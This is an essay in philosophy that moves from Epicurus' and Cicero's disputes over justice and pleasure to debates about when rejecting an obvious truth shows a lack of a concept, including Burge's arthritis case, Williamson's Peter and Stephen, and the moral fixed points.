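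Epicurus treats justice in the same way. Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BCE whom Asmis quotes, says that his school shares most people's preconception of what is just but disagrees with them about what fits it. Someone who thinks a law is just can test that opinion by watching whether the law benefits the people who live under it. But the test only settles a dispute between people who agree about what a benefit is. Plato would count damage to a person's soul as a harm even if the person felt fine, and Epicurus would not.

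By his own theory, then, Epicurus should say that Plato has the concept of justice but has added a false supposition to it, that justice is something in itself. That would make their dispute a difference of theory. How large the difference is depends on what the preconception contains, and scholars disagree about that.

Asmis finds three features in the preconception of justice: a compact, a benefit, and the specification that the benefit is not harming one another. Epicurus sets these out in Doctrines 31 to 35, before he uses the word "preconception", and she takes them to be necessary features that call the ordinary idea of justice to mind. O'Keefe also puts the agreement first, since what is just in particular cases depends on what people have agreed, but he denies that this makes justice merely conventional. Robitzsch also treats agreements as central, though he stresses that the common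 good limits what they can make just. He describes the preconception more loosely, as the practical understanding of justice available to people at the time. Asmis reports that he rejects her view that preconceptions can be complex.

Betegh and Tsouna offer a way to reduce the disagreement. They argue that a preconception is an unordered list of properties and can be stated correctly in more than one way. For example, Epicurus described body as having size, shape and resistance, and elsewhere as having three-dimensional extension and resistance. Similarly, "a compact not to harm" and "a mutual benefit among people who live together" might be two descriptions of one preconception of justice.

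Plato poses a difficulty for the view that the preconception of justice includes a compact. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a just person harms nobody, and he plainly thinks that justice benefits a community, but he does not think it is a compact. When Epicurus tests laws against the preconception in Doctrines 37 and 38, he asks only whether they bring mutual advantage. Asmis replies that Epicurus had no need to mention the compact again. Still, Philodemus' claim that most people share the preconception is easier to believe if the compact is not part of it. Glaucon presents the contract story as something people commonly say, but Plato, who wrote a whole book about justice, did not believe it.

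Even if the compact belongs to the preconception, Plato might still have the concept, just as most people have a true concept of god yet contradict it. But if people can contradict any part of a concept and still have it, Epicurus needs a way to tell the concept from what people add to it. He answers that preconceptions are self-evident. As Betegh and Tsouna observe, critics could say that this begs the question. Plato could reply that the compact is the false addition, and Epicurus would have trouble refuting him without assuming his own theory.

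### Did Epicurus know what "pleasure" means?

Cicero, the Roman statesman, accused Epicurus of a more basic failure. In the second book of *On Ends* (*De Finibus Bonorum et Malorum*), he stages a debate between himself and an Epicurean called Torquatus. He starts from a rule in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that people should agree on what they are discussing before they discuss it, and asks for a definition of pleasure. Torquatus asks who needs one, since everybody knows what pleasure is. Theopompus had said much the same about justice. The answer is natural for an Epicurean, because the school started from preconceptions and distrusted definitions.

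Cicero replies that either Epicurus or the rest of mankind does not know what pleasure is. Everyone else uses the word for an agreeable feeling that stirs the senses. Epicurus sometimes does too, but he also uses it for having no pain. Torquatus accepts this and says that having no pain is the most intense pleasure possible.

Cicero then asks Torquatus about thirst. Torquatus agrees that a thirsty man enjoys drinking, but says this pleasure is different from the pleasure of having quenched his thirst. Drinking is a "kinetic" pleasure, which accompanies a process, and the state afterwards is a "static" one. Cicero asks why two such different things have the same name. Torquatus answers that once all pain is gone, pleasure can vary in kind but cannot increase. Cicero says he understands how pleasure can vary, as a poem or a speech can, but not why Torquatus calls the painless state "pleasure".

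A little later Cicero asks about a man who is not thirsty and mixes a drink for someone who is. Does he feel the same pleasure as the thirsty man who drinks it? Torquatus calls this quibbling and demands speeches instead of questions. He could have given a better answer by saying that the man mixing the drink has static pleasure and the man drinking it has kinetic pleasure. But he would still have had to say that the man mixing the drink is enjoying the highest pleasure there is.

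Cicero distinguishes three conditions: pleasure, pain, and the absence of both. A man eating a good dinner is in the first, a man on the rack is in the second, and a vast number of people are in the third. He appeals to common usage to support this. It irritates him that the Epicureans keep saying he does not understand what Epicurus means by pleasure. He knows Greek and Latin, and he thinks no Latin word matches a Greek one better than *voluptas* matches *hēdonē*. He adds that if the school's recruits from country villages can understand the word, so can he. The Epicureans admit that he knows what pleasure is and complain only that he does not know what Epicurus means by it, so Cicero concludes that Epicurus is "speaking an idiom of his own".

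Each side now accuses the other of not understanding a word. But Cicero does not think that every dispute about the good is like this. Aristippus held that the chief good is pleasure, and he did not count the absence of pain as pleasure. Hieronymus of Rhodes held that the chief good is the absence of pain, which he never called pleasure, and he did not think pleasure was worth wanting. Cicero says that both speak faultless Greek and that they really disagree. He objects to Epicurus for using the word "pleasure" for both of these goods. In some places Epicurus sounds like Aristippus, saying he cannot imagine any good apart from things like food, drink and music, and in others he sounds like Hieronymus.

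Cicero's objection mixes a complaint about language with a complaint about experience. He says he could more easily tolerate one name for both pleasure and freedom from pain, but he finds it impossible that they are the same feeling. If Epicurus had only given "pleasure" an extra meaning, he could have said so. But if he thinks that being free of pain is a pleasant experience, he is making a claim about human feelings, and people who understand the word can still disagree about whether that claim is true.

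Epicureans reply that freedom from pain really is the greatest pleasure. According to the *Principal Doctrines*, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, and after that bodily pleasure only becomes more varied. To the flesh, pleasure seems limitless, and it takes thought to recognize the limit. Someone whose toothache has just stopped might well agree with Torquatus that nothing is more pleasant than freedom from pain.

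The meaning of the Greek word also gives Epicurus some support. Peter Saint-Andre, who translated the *Doctrines*, notes that *hēdonē* covers any physical, emotional or mental state that has sweetness in it, while the English "pleasure" sounds more bodily. Cicero first defines pleasure as a stirring of the senses, but then grants that *voluptas* can also mean gladness of mind. Ordinary usage was therefore wider than his first definition, and might have included quiet contentment.

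The reply is not sufficient, though. The end of a toothache is pleasant because it contrasts with the pain, but a month later the same person feels nothing in particular about their teeth. Cicero's man with the jug is in the same state. An Epicurean can say that the man is enjoying himself without noticing. But Epicurus argued that pleasure is good because anyone can feel that it is, so he cannot appeal to a feeling that people do not notice.

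Epicurus's own method also counts against him, because he told people to start from the first notion that goes with a word. Betegh and Tsouna report that some later Epicureans thought there was a preconception of pleasure, which all users of the word would presumably share. If so, the fact that most speakers would not call the man with the jug pleased is evidence about what that preconception contains. The Epicureans could reply that most speakers have added a false supposition, but they would again need a way to show it.

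Epicurus has the concept of pleasure, since he uses the word like everyone else when he talks about food and music. But he also applies it to a state that most speakers would not call pleasure, and his followers more or less concede this when they say that critics do not understand what he means. A more generous reading is that he wanted to change how people used the word, a kind of argument that philosophers now call metalinguistic negotiation.

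Replacing a disputed word with a description, as the two doctors could do with "aid in dying", shows how much of each dispute is verbal. Epicurus says that pleasure is the greatest good, and Hieronymus says that it is not even desirable. If we replace "pleasure" with "freedom from pain" in Epicurus's claim, most of their disagreement disappears. His disagreement with Aristippus remains, because Aristippus would still choose the dinner. His disagreement with Plato also remains when we state it without the word "just", because they would still disagree about whether a theft harms a thief who never gets caught and never worries about it.

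## When does rejecting an obvious truth show that someone lacks a concept?

Cicero concluded that Epicurus used the word "pleasure" in his own way, because he applied it to something other speakers did not. Some present-day philosophers apply a similar method to much simpler words. Suppose a woman agrees that Mary ate the apple and the pear, and then denies that Mary ate the apple. She is sincere and heard the question properly. She seems to mean something different by "and" than the rest of us do.

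### Having a concept by accepting something

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke built a theory on this reaction. His guiding principle, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Unpacking a dog*, is that a theory of concepts should be a theory of what it takes to possess them. The principle would be empty if the only condition for having a concept were having it, so Peacocke looked for conditions that help explain the concept. To have the concept of conjunction ("and"), a thinker must find certain inferences, such as the step from "A and B" to "A", "primitively compelling" because of their form.

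Paul Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, explains that an inference is primitively compelling for a thinker if she finds it compelling without having derived it from other beliefs or having to check it against anything else. This definition excludes knowledge that has nothing to do with understanding a word. For example, a child can understand "and" without knowing the many truths about conjunction that a logician accepts.

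Boghossian defends a view of this kind because he wants to explain how people can know some things just by thinking. Anyone who understands the word "square" seems entitled to believe that all squares have four sides, without inspecting any. He distinguishes two ways in which understanding could justify a belief. The first is that accepting an inference can be part of understanding a word, as accepting the inference from "A and B" to "A" is part of understanding "and". The second is that understanding a word can give people grounds for a belief they don't yet hold. For example, the usual definition of "quadrilateral" mentions four line segments joined end to end but not angles, so people can understand the word and still have to work out that quadrilaterals have four interior angles.

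A person who denies that quadrilaterals have four interior angles may have the concept of a quadrilateral and just have reasoned badly. But if accepting a claim is part of having a concept, then anyone who sincerely rejects the claim lacks the concept.

The usual example outside logic is "Every vixen is a female fox". Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, recalls another, which Paul Grice and Peter Strawson published in 1956. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we won't believe him, but we would have to if the child explained the theory to us. If the man says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, nothing the child did could convince us. We would conclude that the man does not know the meaning of one of his words.

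Inferring that someone lacks a concept because they reject an obvious truth lets people end an argument without answering the other side's reasons, so the inference needs to be sound. It also doesn't show that the person is wrong because, as Wikforss points out, accepting a claim could be part of understanding a word even if the claim were false. Many philosophers think that anyone who understands a vague word like "heap" must accept that taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applied repeatedly, that principle implies that a single grain is a heap, so it cannot be true. Someone who rejected it might lack the ordinary concept of a heap and still be right.

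### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

The philosopher Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a man who misunderstands the word "arthritis" but apparently has the concept anyway. The man is intelligent and speaks English well. He correctly believes that he has had arthritis for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, as any dictionary would confirm. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

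Burge next imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his sensations and the words he hears and speaks are the same until he talks to the doctor. But in this community, doctors, lexicographers and informed lay people also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. When he says he has arthritis in his thigh, he is using the word as they do.

In Burge's interpretation of the second story, the imagined community's word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does, so he probably has no thoughts about arthritis. In the original story he has many. Since nothing inside him differs, the difference must come from the people around him. Burge concluded that what a person thinks depends partly on their society.

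The original story already creates a problem for anyone who infers that people lack a concept because they reject an obvious truth about it. The patient rejects something close to a definition of arthritis. Yet we would naturally say that he has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about another ailment that only he calls "arthritis". If he had been thinking about another ailment, the doctor would not have contradicted him, and he would have had no reason to change his mind. He understands the concept incompletely, but he can still think and talk with it.

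*Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (Sawyer 2003) discusses an objection that Wikforss raised in 2001 to Burge's arthritis example. She suggests that the patient may have made no mistake about the concept. Doctors could one day discover that arthritis affects ligaments as well as joints, and then the two communities would have different theories of one disease. Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that the word correctly applies only to joints, and that Wikforss has confused what the patient's friends could know with what is true in the story. That seems right, but the objection also shows that a patient who has misunderstood the word and a patient with an original theory of arthritis could sound alike until the doctor answered them.

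### The man who doubts that sofas are for sitting on

In 1986 Burge described a theorist of this sort, a man he calls A. A uses the word "sofa" reliably and has learned the usual truisms about sofas, but he begins to doubt them. He suspects that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts, and that everyone is mistaken in thinking of them as furniture. He is willing to test this and proposes reasonable ways to do it, presumably including sitting on many sofas.

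A also has a double, B, who lives in a place where the objects that look like sofas are works of art or religious artefacts. Most of them would collapse if anyone sat on them. Everybody else there knows this, but B thinks his neighbours believe the objects are furniture, and he starts to doubt that belief. His doubt is correct, but he is wrong about what his neighbours believe. A understands his neighbours' beliefs correctly and is mistaken about sofas themselves.

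A rejects the claim that sofas are upholstered furniture for two or more people to sit on, which is about as close to a definition as everyday speech gets. Burge says A "may be a sophisticate" and explains how A can reject the claim coherently. Competent speakers settle on a definition by thinking about typical examples and agreeing about what they are. Because the definition depends on the examples, closer study of them can show that it is wrong, as it can with gold. Sawyer contrasts A with someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas". That person applies the concept to the wrong things, so her grasp of it is incomplete. A can pick out the sofas in any furniture shop, so he grasps the concept fully but has a false theory of what sofas are.

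The patient and A respond differently to the standard view. The patient did not know it, and he changed his mind as soon as he heard it. He had picked up the word "arthritis" from conversation or reading, and nothing he came across had discouraged him from applying it to his thigh. He has no argument that arthritis can occur outside joints. A already knows what people believe about sofas and has a hypothesis about what they have got wrong. A dictionary settles the patient's question, but A could say that its compilers share the common error. He would have to take notice if sofas kept supporting people's weight, as would his critics if sofas kept collapsing.

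Deference to correction is the hardest of these differences to interpret. When the patient accepts the correction, he shows both that he had misunderstood the word and that he had been trying to talk about the same disease as his doctor. Refusing correction does not make someone a theorist. If the patient had insisted that the arthritis was in his thigh and had nothing to add, he would be no more like A, and we would have less reason to think that he meant arthritis.

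### Peter and Stephen

Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 2007 that logic leaves room for surprises, just as words for furniture and diseases do. A defender of Peacocke could concede the point about those words but say that logic is different. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (University of Notre Dame, 2011) sets out Williamson's argument, which is about the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen".

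Peter rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" because he thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Stephen believes that foxes exist, but he has a theory about vague words. He thinks that "vixen" has borderline cases, and that a sentence calling a borderline animal a vixen is neither true nor false. He concludes that "Every vixen is a vixen", which covers the borderline animals too, is neither true nor false, so he doesn't accept it either.

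Williamson's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If understanding any sentence requires accepting it, then understanding "Every vixen is a vixen" does.
2. Peter and Stephen understand the sentence.
3. Neither of them accepts it.
4. So understanding it does not require accepting it.
5. So no sentence is such that understanding it requires accepting it.

Nearly all the debate has been about the second step. Williamson supports it by describing the two men in more detail. They speak English fluently, and each could have published articles defending his view of how "every" works. Both insist that they are using the word in its ordinary sense. Williamson thinks that they, like most philosophers, are competent speakers who are "a bit odd in some of their views".

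The logician Vann McGee published apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "If A then B" and "A" to "B". In one of them, polls before the 1980 American election put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to think that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. By modus ponens it follows that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter was second in the polls. If McGee is right, a competent speaker can reasonably reject some cases of modus ponens. If he is wrong, as most philosophers think, he is a competent speaker with a false theory of "if". Neither possibility suggests that he doesn't understand the word.

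In the final step, Williamson goes beyond the examples. He thinks the same method would work for any sentence, and concludes that understanding alone gives philosophers almost nothing to go on. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* recommends scepticism about conclusions that sweeping.

### Have they changed the meaning?

One reply is that Peter and Stephen no longer mean what we mean by "every". Perhaps Peter's word means "every, and there is at least one". Williamson answers that having a wrong theory about a word does not give it a new meaning. Other people can also report such views in their own words. If a man thought that some immature male foxes were vixens, his neighbours could truly say, "He thinks that some vixens are male." They could not truly say this if his word "vixen" meant something else.

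A subtler reply is that the dissenters still accept the claim implicitly. A theory might stop someone from assenting without removing their disposition to assent, just as handcuffs stop a prisoner from hitting out without removing the disposition to do so. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, develops this with an expert called Vanna, who rejects the step from "A and B" to "A" because she thinks it fails in some remote case, such as in quantum mechanics. Vanna may still feel inclined to accept the step whenever she considers it on its own. If so, she meets Peacocke's condition of finding it primitively compelling, even though she rejects it all things considered.

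Williamson replies that dispositions are often habits, and people lose habits. After enough years, Vanna might feel no pull toward the inference. She would still remember accepting it, expect other people to accept it, and be able to tell them why she thinks they are wrong. She would see herself as having escaped the prejudices of a bigoted community.

Boghossian doubts that Vanna would still have our concept by then. A child who refused to conclude that Mary ate the apple, and gave no reason, would not count as having learned "and". He sees no reason to treat Vanna differently just because she used to be an expert, since experts can replace a concept without noticing. In his view, Einstein's word "simultaneous" expressed a different concept after relativity than before, and saying so does not insult Einstein.

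Boghossian accuses Williamson of begging the question by using the word "and" to describe the thoughts of the woman in the example. But Boghossian's own view that she has lost the concept rests on little more than his intuition about the case.

Boghossian also makes a concession that weakens the original inference. Paolo Casalegno imagined a woman whose disability prevents her from drawing any inferences, but who can look at a table and correctly report that the box is red and the book is blue. Casalegno thought she would know what "and" means. Boghossian replies in part that he is describing the "full mastery" of an expert, and that we might grant "mere possession" of the concept to someone who falls short of it. If so, a person who rejects the step from "A and B" to "A" may lack only full mastery. That person would be in the same position as the arthritis patient, who has the concept and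 needs to learn more about it.

Wikforss offers the most convincing compromise. She agrees with Williamson that no single sentence can test understanding, and she finds it ad hoc to credit Peter with a hidden disposition that he never shows. But she notices that Williamson always supplies a story to explain the odd belief. In his version, the man who calls a three-year-old an adult believes, for example, that polluted water has slowed the local people's development. Without some such story, she thinks, we would not be inclined to call the man competent. She borrows another example from Burge, about someone who claims to drink orangutans for breakfast. He probably means orange juice. But if a quack has sold him a miracle cure labelled as orangutan juice, he means orangutans and has a false belief about his breakfast.

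Williamson says that these stories only help us follow what the speaker means, and that a speaker with the same pattern of assent and no theory would be just as competent. This is hard to believe of someone who denies obvious things at random. Still, Wikforss doesn't say how much oddity a story can excuse, and people often have reasons they have never put into words. A speaker's failure to give a reason is therefore better evidence of misunderstanding after someone has asked for one.

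### A checklist

These cases suggest some questions to ask about a person who rejects what others find obvious:

- Do they know the standard view, and know that they are departing from it?
- Can they give reasons that fit with their other beliefs?
- Do they use the word as others do outside the disputed cases?
- Can they see why other people find the claim obvious?
- Do they answer a correction with an argument, or just give way?
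- Would they and their critics accept the result of the same test?

A person who does well on most of these questions probably has a different theory. No single question is decisive, and the last is about both parties, so a bad answer to it cannot show which of them is confused.

Epicurus' denial that justice exists in itself looks more like a difference of theory than a lack of the concept when judged by the list. It is doubtful that he was rejecting an obvious truth, since many Greeks had probably never considered the question. But a Platonist might have found it obvious that justice exists in itself, and could have accused him of not knowing what justice is. Epicurus seems to have known that he was contradicting someone, because he stated the doctrine as a denial. His reasons fit together, since the same theory of compacts explains why laws can stop being just and why there is no injustice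 towards animals. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that he would have agreed with Plato about theft and embezzlement. He could also explain why justice looks like one unchanging thing, because he thought that in general it is the same for everyone.

Epicurus does worse on the question about tests, since he and Plato disagreed about what counts as a benefit, but that is equally a problem for Plato. Epicurus does less well on the list when the word is "pleasure", because he departs from its ordinary usage in many everyday cases.

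### Where there is no doctor to ask

The arthritis patient was right to defer to his doctor, who knew more about arthritis. Moral words have no agreed experts of this kind. Almost any adult can correct the trainee who thinks that "wrong" means "illegal". But suppose the palliative-care physician dropped his objection to the lethal prescription as soon as an ethics committee ruled against him, without asking any questions. His colleagues would be more likely to think that he had stopped considering the question than that he had corrected a misunderstanding. Once someone has learned the basic use of a moral word, readiness to defer is only weak evidence of competence.

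Deference can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Imagine a society in which every respected speaker counts slavery as just, and a woman who says it is unjust. She is more like A than like the arthritis patient, though her neighbours might tell her that she has misunderstood the word "just". She agrees with them that it is unjust to take a bribe or punish an innocent man, and she argues from those cases that their account of justice is mistaken. Burge's later work allows for her challenge, since he holds that the agreement behind a community's meanings is "itself, in principle, open to challenge".

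The comparison with sofas has limits. Sawyer thinks that what a concept refers to partly determines which concept it is, and she sets aside concepts that refer to nothing. If error theorists are right, the concept of wrongness refers to nothing, so there is nothing for a better definition of it to fit. Even if they are wrong, nobody can settle whether slavery is unjust with a physical test, as one can test a claim about sofas by sitting on one. In many moral disputes, the two sides will have no shared test, however competent they are.

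Non-naturalist moral realists, who think that moral facts are not part of the natural world, have to explain how people's moral beliefs could match those facts other than by luck. One proposed explanation is that anyone competent with moral words is guaranteed to have some true moral beliefs. Werner (2018), in *Why conceptual competence won't help the non-naturalist epistemologist*, argues that non-naturalists who give this explanation can no longer account for the robustly normative content of moral beliefs, which is roughly their bearing on what we really ought to do. If he is right, non-naturalists cannot use a person's competence with the word "wrong" to explain why that person is reliable about what is wrong.

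Williamson's comparison between Vanna and someone who has escaped a bigoted community is also more persuasive in ethics than in logic. A woman who grew up finding interracial marriage obviously wrong may later feel no pull towards that view and be unable to explain its appeal except by her upbringing. When a speaker says something similar about "and", Boghossian treats it as a reason to doubt that the speaker still has the concept, but nobody should say that this woman has lost the concept of wrongness. Boghossian could reply, surely correctly, that disapproving of such marriages was never part of the concept, but he would then have to say which moral claims, if any, are part of it.

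## Are there moral claims that no competent person can deny?

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, give a list of moral claims that they think belong to our moral concepts. They call these claims moral fixed points, and they hold that anyone who denies one shows some conceptual deficiency. Their ten examples include these:

- It is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure.
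- It is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you.
- It is wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on merely because keeping it is inconvenient.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than our own.

"Wrong" here means pro tanto wrong, meaning that the act has something wrong with it, though a strong enough reason for doing it might outweigh that. The claims also cover only beings like us in a world like ours. If people came back to life shortly after being killed, killing them might not be even pro tanto wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say their list is incomplete and could contain mistakes.

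These claims are about how people should behave, unlike "Every vixen is a female fox". Many philosophers have assumed that we could never establish anything so substantial from concepts alone. Williamson would object for a different reason, since he thinks a competent speaker can reject even "Every vixen is a vixen".

### How a moral claim could be a conceptual truth

Peacocke explained concepts by asking what it takes to have one, whereas Cuneo and Shafer-Landau start with what concepts are. They adopt a traditional view, which they trace from Aristotle to the logician Gottlob Frege, that a concept is an abstract way of thinking about something and exists whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, concepts make up propositions, which are the things people believe. Each concept also has an essence. The word "wrong" could have meant something else, but the concept of being wrong could not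 have been about anything except wrongness.

A claim of the form "x is F" is a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept F guarantees that whatever falls under x also falls under F. Their usual example is "Recreational slaughter is wrong", where recreational slaughter means killing people for fun. If the essence of the concept "wrong" guarantees that every such killing is wrong, then the claim is a conceptual truth and needs no further fact in the world to make it true.

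Conceptual truths can be hard to see. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time but does not know what time it is, so justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau count this as a conceptual truth, even though it was far from obvious before Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963.

They have no general test for conceptual truths, but they list four marks:

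1. The claim is necessarily true, if it is true at all.
2. It is part of the framework of its subject, so that someone who rejects it has probably started talking about something else.
3. Its denial bewilders people who grasp the concepts.
4. People can know it a priori, which means by understanding it and without evidence from experience.

"Sets with the same members are the same set" has these marks, and Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think the fixed points have them too. As evidence for the third mark, they cite Sharon Street, who rejects moral realism but wrote that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of her captive mother is wrong.

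Bewilderment is the least reliable of the four marks, because people are also bewildered by claims they have never heard. In the society where every respected speaker counted slavery as just, the woman who called it unjust would have bewildered her neighbours. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim only that the four together are good evidence.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also need to explain how the essence of "wrong" could contain anything about human beings. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Kit Fine. The set whose only member is Socrates contains Socrates by its nature, and Socrates is by nature a man, so containing a man is indirectly part of the set's nature. In the same way, "wrong" applies only to what rational agents do, rational agents are beings who act on intentions, ordinary humans are such beings, and ordinary humans are mortal and can suffer. This chain connects the concept of wrongness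 with creatures like us. They concede that it doesn't establish that killing those creatures for fun is wrong, and for that step they still depend on the four marks.

### Disagreement inside limits

Critics of moral realism often argue that if there were moral truths, or if anyone knew them, informed people would not disagree about morality for so long. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that only disagreement among competent people counts. Tens of millions of people reject the scientific consensus that the Earth is more than 7,000 years old, but this gives geologists no reason to doubt their conclusions.

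They then claim that nearly everyone, across times and cultures, has accepted the fixed points. They also claim that fully competent people could not disagree about them even in ideal conditions, because full competence includes a disposition to affirm them. On this view, people argue about war, punishment or assisted death within limits that all competent thinkers accept.

The second claim is true by definition, much like Epictetus' claim that preconceptions never conflict. If accepting the fixed points is part of being competent, no competent person will reject one, whatever people believe. So the argument depends on the claim that acceptance is nearly universal. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau cite no survey for this claim, but it is plausible, largely because of how they word the examples. "Simply for pleasure" and "just because they have inconvenienced you" rule out every excuse a torturer might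 give, and most people who have done terrible things had an excuse. Hermann Göring, whom they mention, justified the slaughter he ordered by his ardent love of his people, and he could still have agreed that it is wrong to kill for fun.

The reply therefore works against a critic who says that disagreement leaves no moral knowledge at all. It is much less help to anyone who wants to know whether a particular war is just. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau accept this, and say it is an open question how much else people can work out from the fixed points.

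### The cost

Error theorists think that nothing is morally wrong, so they have to deny that it is wrong to kill people for fun. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe such a person, whom they call the nihilist. He may be horrified by killings like these, may admit that they seem wrong to him, and would perhaps never hurt anyone. But he denies that they are wrong, so on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's account he is conceptually deficient.

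They distinguish four ways in which this could be true of someone:

- He lacks the concept altogether.
- His grasp is inadequate, and he doesn't see that it applies to some paradigm cases.
- His grasp is confused. He might think, for example, that "wrong" does not apply to what soldiers do to a conquered enemy.
- He fails to appreciate or acknowledge what the concept plainly implies, perhaps because an argument has persuaded him otherwise.

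Most error theorists would belong in the last group. J. L. Mackie persuaded many of them with his argument from queerness, which is that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think the argument is unsound, but they don't think people who accept it are making a silly mistake.

The charge is milder than the word "deficiency" suggests. The trainee who uses "wrong" to mean "illegal" lacks the concept of wrongness, but a philosopher convinced by Mackie can think and talk about it as well as anybody. If she is mistaken, the error looks more like one of reasoning or metaphysics than a failure to grasp what "wrong" means.

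Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are harder on immoralists, who put forward a rival set of norms. Their example is Nietzsche, who at times celebrated power and the humiliation of the weak. They think someone who sincerely calls recreational slaughter admirable may mean something non-moral, such as that the slaughter serves his ends. In that case, he and his critics disagree about what to do but not about morality. If he instead means that it is morally admirable, they think he has made a conceptual error as well as a moral one. They do not think this is uncharitable, since almost everyone already believes that the immoralist is badly wrong about something.

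### Are error theorists deficient?

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, turns the cost into an objection. He is sympathetic to non-naturalism, but he thinks the charge against error theorists fails and takes the proposal down with it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the fixed points are conceptual truths, anyone who rejects them is conceptually deficient.
2. Error theorists reject them.
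3. Error theorists have moral concepts and understand them, so their deficiency could only be a failure to see what those concepts imply.
4. The only support for accusing them of this failure is that they use a bad method.
5. Their method is not bad.
6. So the accusation has no support, and we may deny that error theorists are deficient.
7. So we may also deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths.

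Ingram defends the third step by pointing out that non-naturalists and error theorists agree that people who call an act wrong mean to ascribe a non-natural property to it. The two sides disagree about whether anything has that property, which is a question about the world.

The fourth step comes from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's complaint that error theorists give up highly evident claims about slaughter because of much more doubtful ones, such as the claim that there are no categorical reasons (reasons that apply to people whatever they want). Ingram replies that philosophers do this all the time. Some deny that time is real or that people have free will, and nobody thinks they have broken the rules. Ordinarily, he says, a philosopher makes her intuitions consistent, looks for a theory that would vindicate them, and revises the theory if it fails. She concludes that the intuitions were mistaken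 only when no revision works. An error theorist may have gone through every stage. If she went wrong at one of them, for instance by finding non-natural properties more mysterious than they are, she made an ordinary philosophical mistake.

The fifth step is convincing, but the sixth does not obviously follow, because a good method can still miss a conceptual truth. Philosophers who thought before 1963 that knowledge was justified true belief missed one, though their method was not bad. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could drop the complaint about method and rest their case on the four marks, which Ingram does not discuss.

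Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, also notices this gap, but his main reply is that Ingram locates the deficiency in the wrong place. Error theorists find it as intuitive as anyone else that torturing children for fun is wrong. They resist the claim only when they reflect on what moral truth would require. So they are competent with moral concepts but "meta-conceptually deficient," meaning that they grasp a conceptual truth but a theory prevents them from acknowledging it as one. Kyriacou calls this "theory-induced blindness," a phrase he borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He suggests that the cause might be an intellectual vice, such as a stubborn attachment to a strict naturalism on which positing few kinds of things matters more than accounting for how things seem.

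Kyriacou's reply may rescue the fixed points, but it implies that someone can be competent with a concept and still reject a conceptual truth about it. Her rejecting that truth would then not show that she lacks competence. To diagnose the disagreement, we would have to find out why she rejects it.

In *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* (2018), Ingram argues that accusing error theorists of vice without evidence is no better than name-calling. If they were narrow-minded about naturalism, we would expect them to defend it everywhere, including in debates about minds and numbers. Mackie more or less did. But a philosopher could easily reject moral properties and also hold that conscious experience is non-natural, and narrow-mindedness about naturalism would not explain her error theory. One could narrow the charge to dogmatism about error theory itself, but it would then predict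 only that error theorists will defend their view, and people generally defend their views.

*Moral Fixed Points, Error Theory and Intellectual Vice* (2023), the latest reply in this exchange, argues that the mere possibility of intellectual vice undermines Ingram's argument. That possibility may prevent him from concluding that the fixed points are not conceptual truths, but it gives no reason to think that any actual error theorist is deficient. An error theorist could also say that non-naturalists might have vices too.

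### "If anything is wrong"

In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) explain how someone could understand moral concepts perfectly and still reject every claim on the list. Streumer has defended an error theory about all normative judgements, but he argues that nobody can believe it, and so he does not believe it himself.

One example in this debate is a Christian who believes that God rewards benevolence, and that a faith without this doctrine would not be Christianity. He may be right about Christianity, but it still would not be a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence, and an atheist can accept that.

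Evers and Streumer think the fixed points are in the same position, because the concepts guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong. Error theorists can accept this conditional, because they deny that anything is wrong. They can also accept most of what Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say about the four marks. They can agree that the fixed points would be necessary if true, that people could know them a priori if they could know them at all, and that a code without them would not be a moral code. They can explain the bewilderment by saying that error theory is emotionally hard to accept.

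One might object that "Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no "if anything is a bachelor" in front of it. Evers and Streumer reply that being a bachelor requires nothing more than being an unmarried man, since the two concepts are the same. Being rewarded by God requires more than being benevolent, since God must also exist. Likewise, being wrong requires more than being a case of slaughter for fun.

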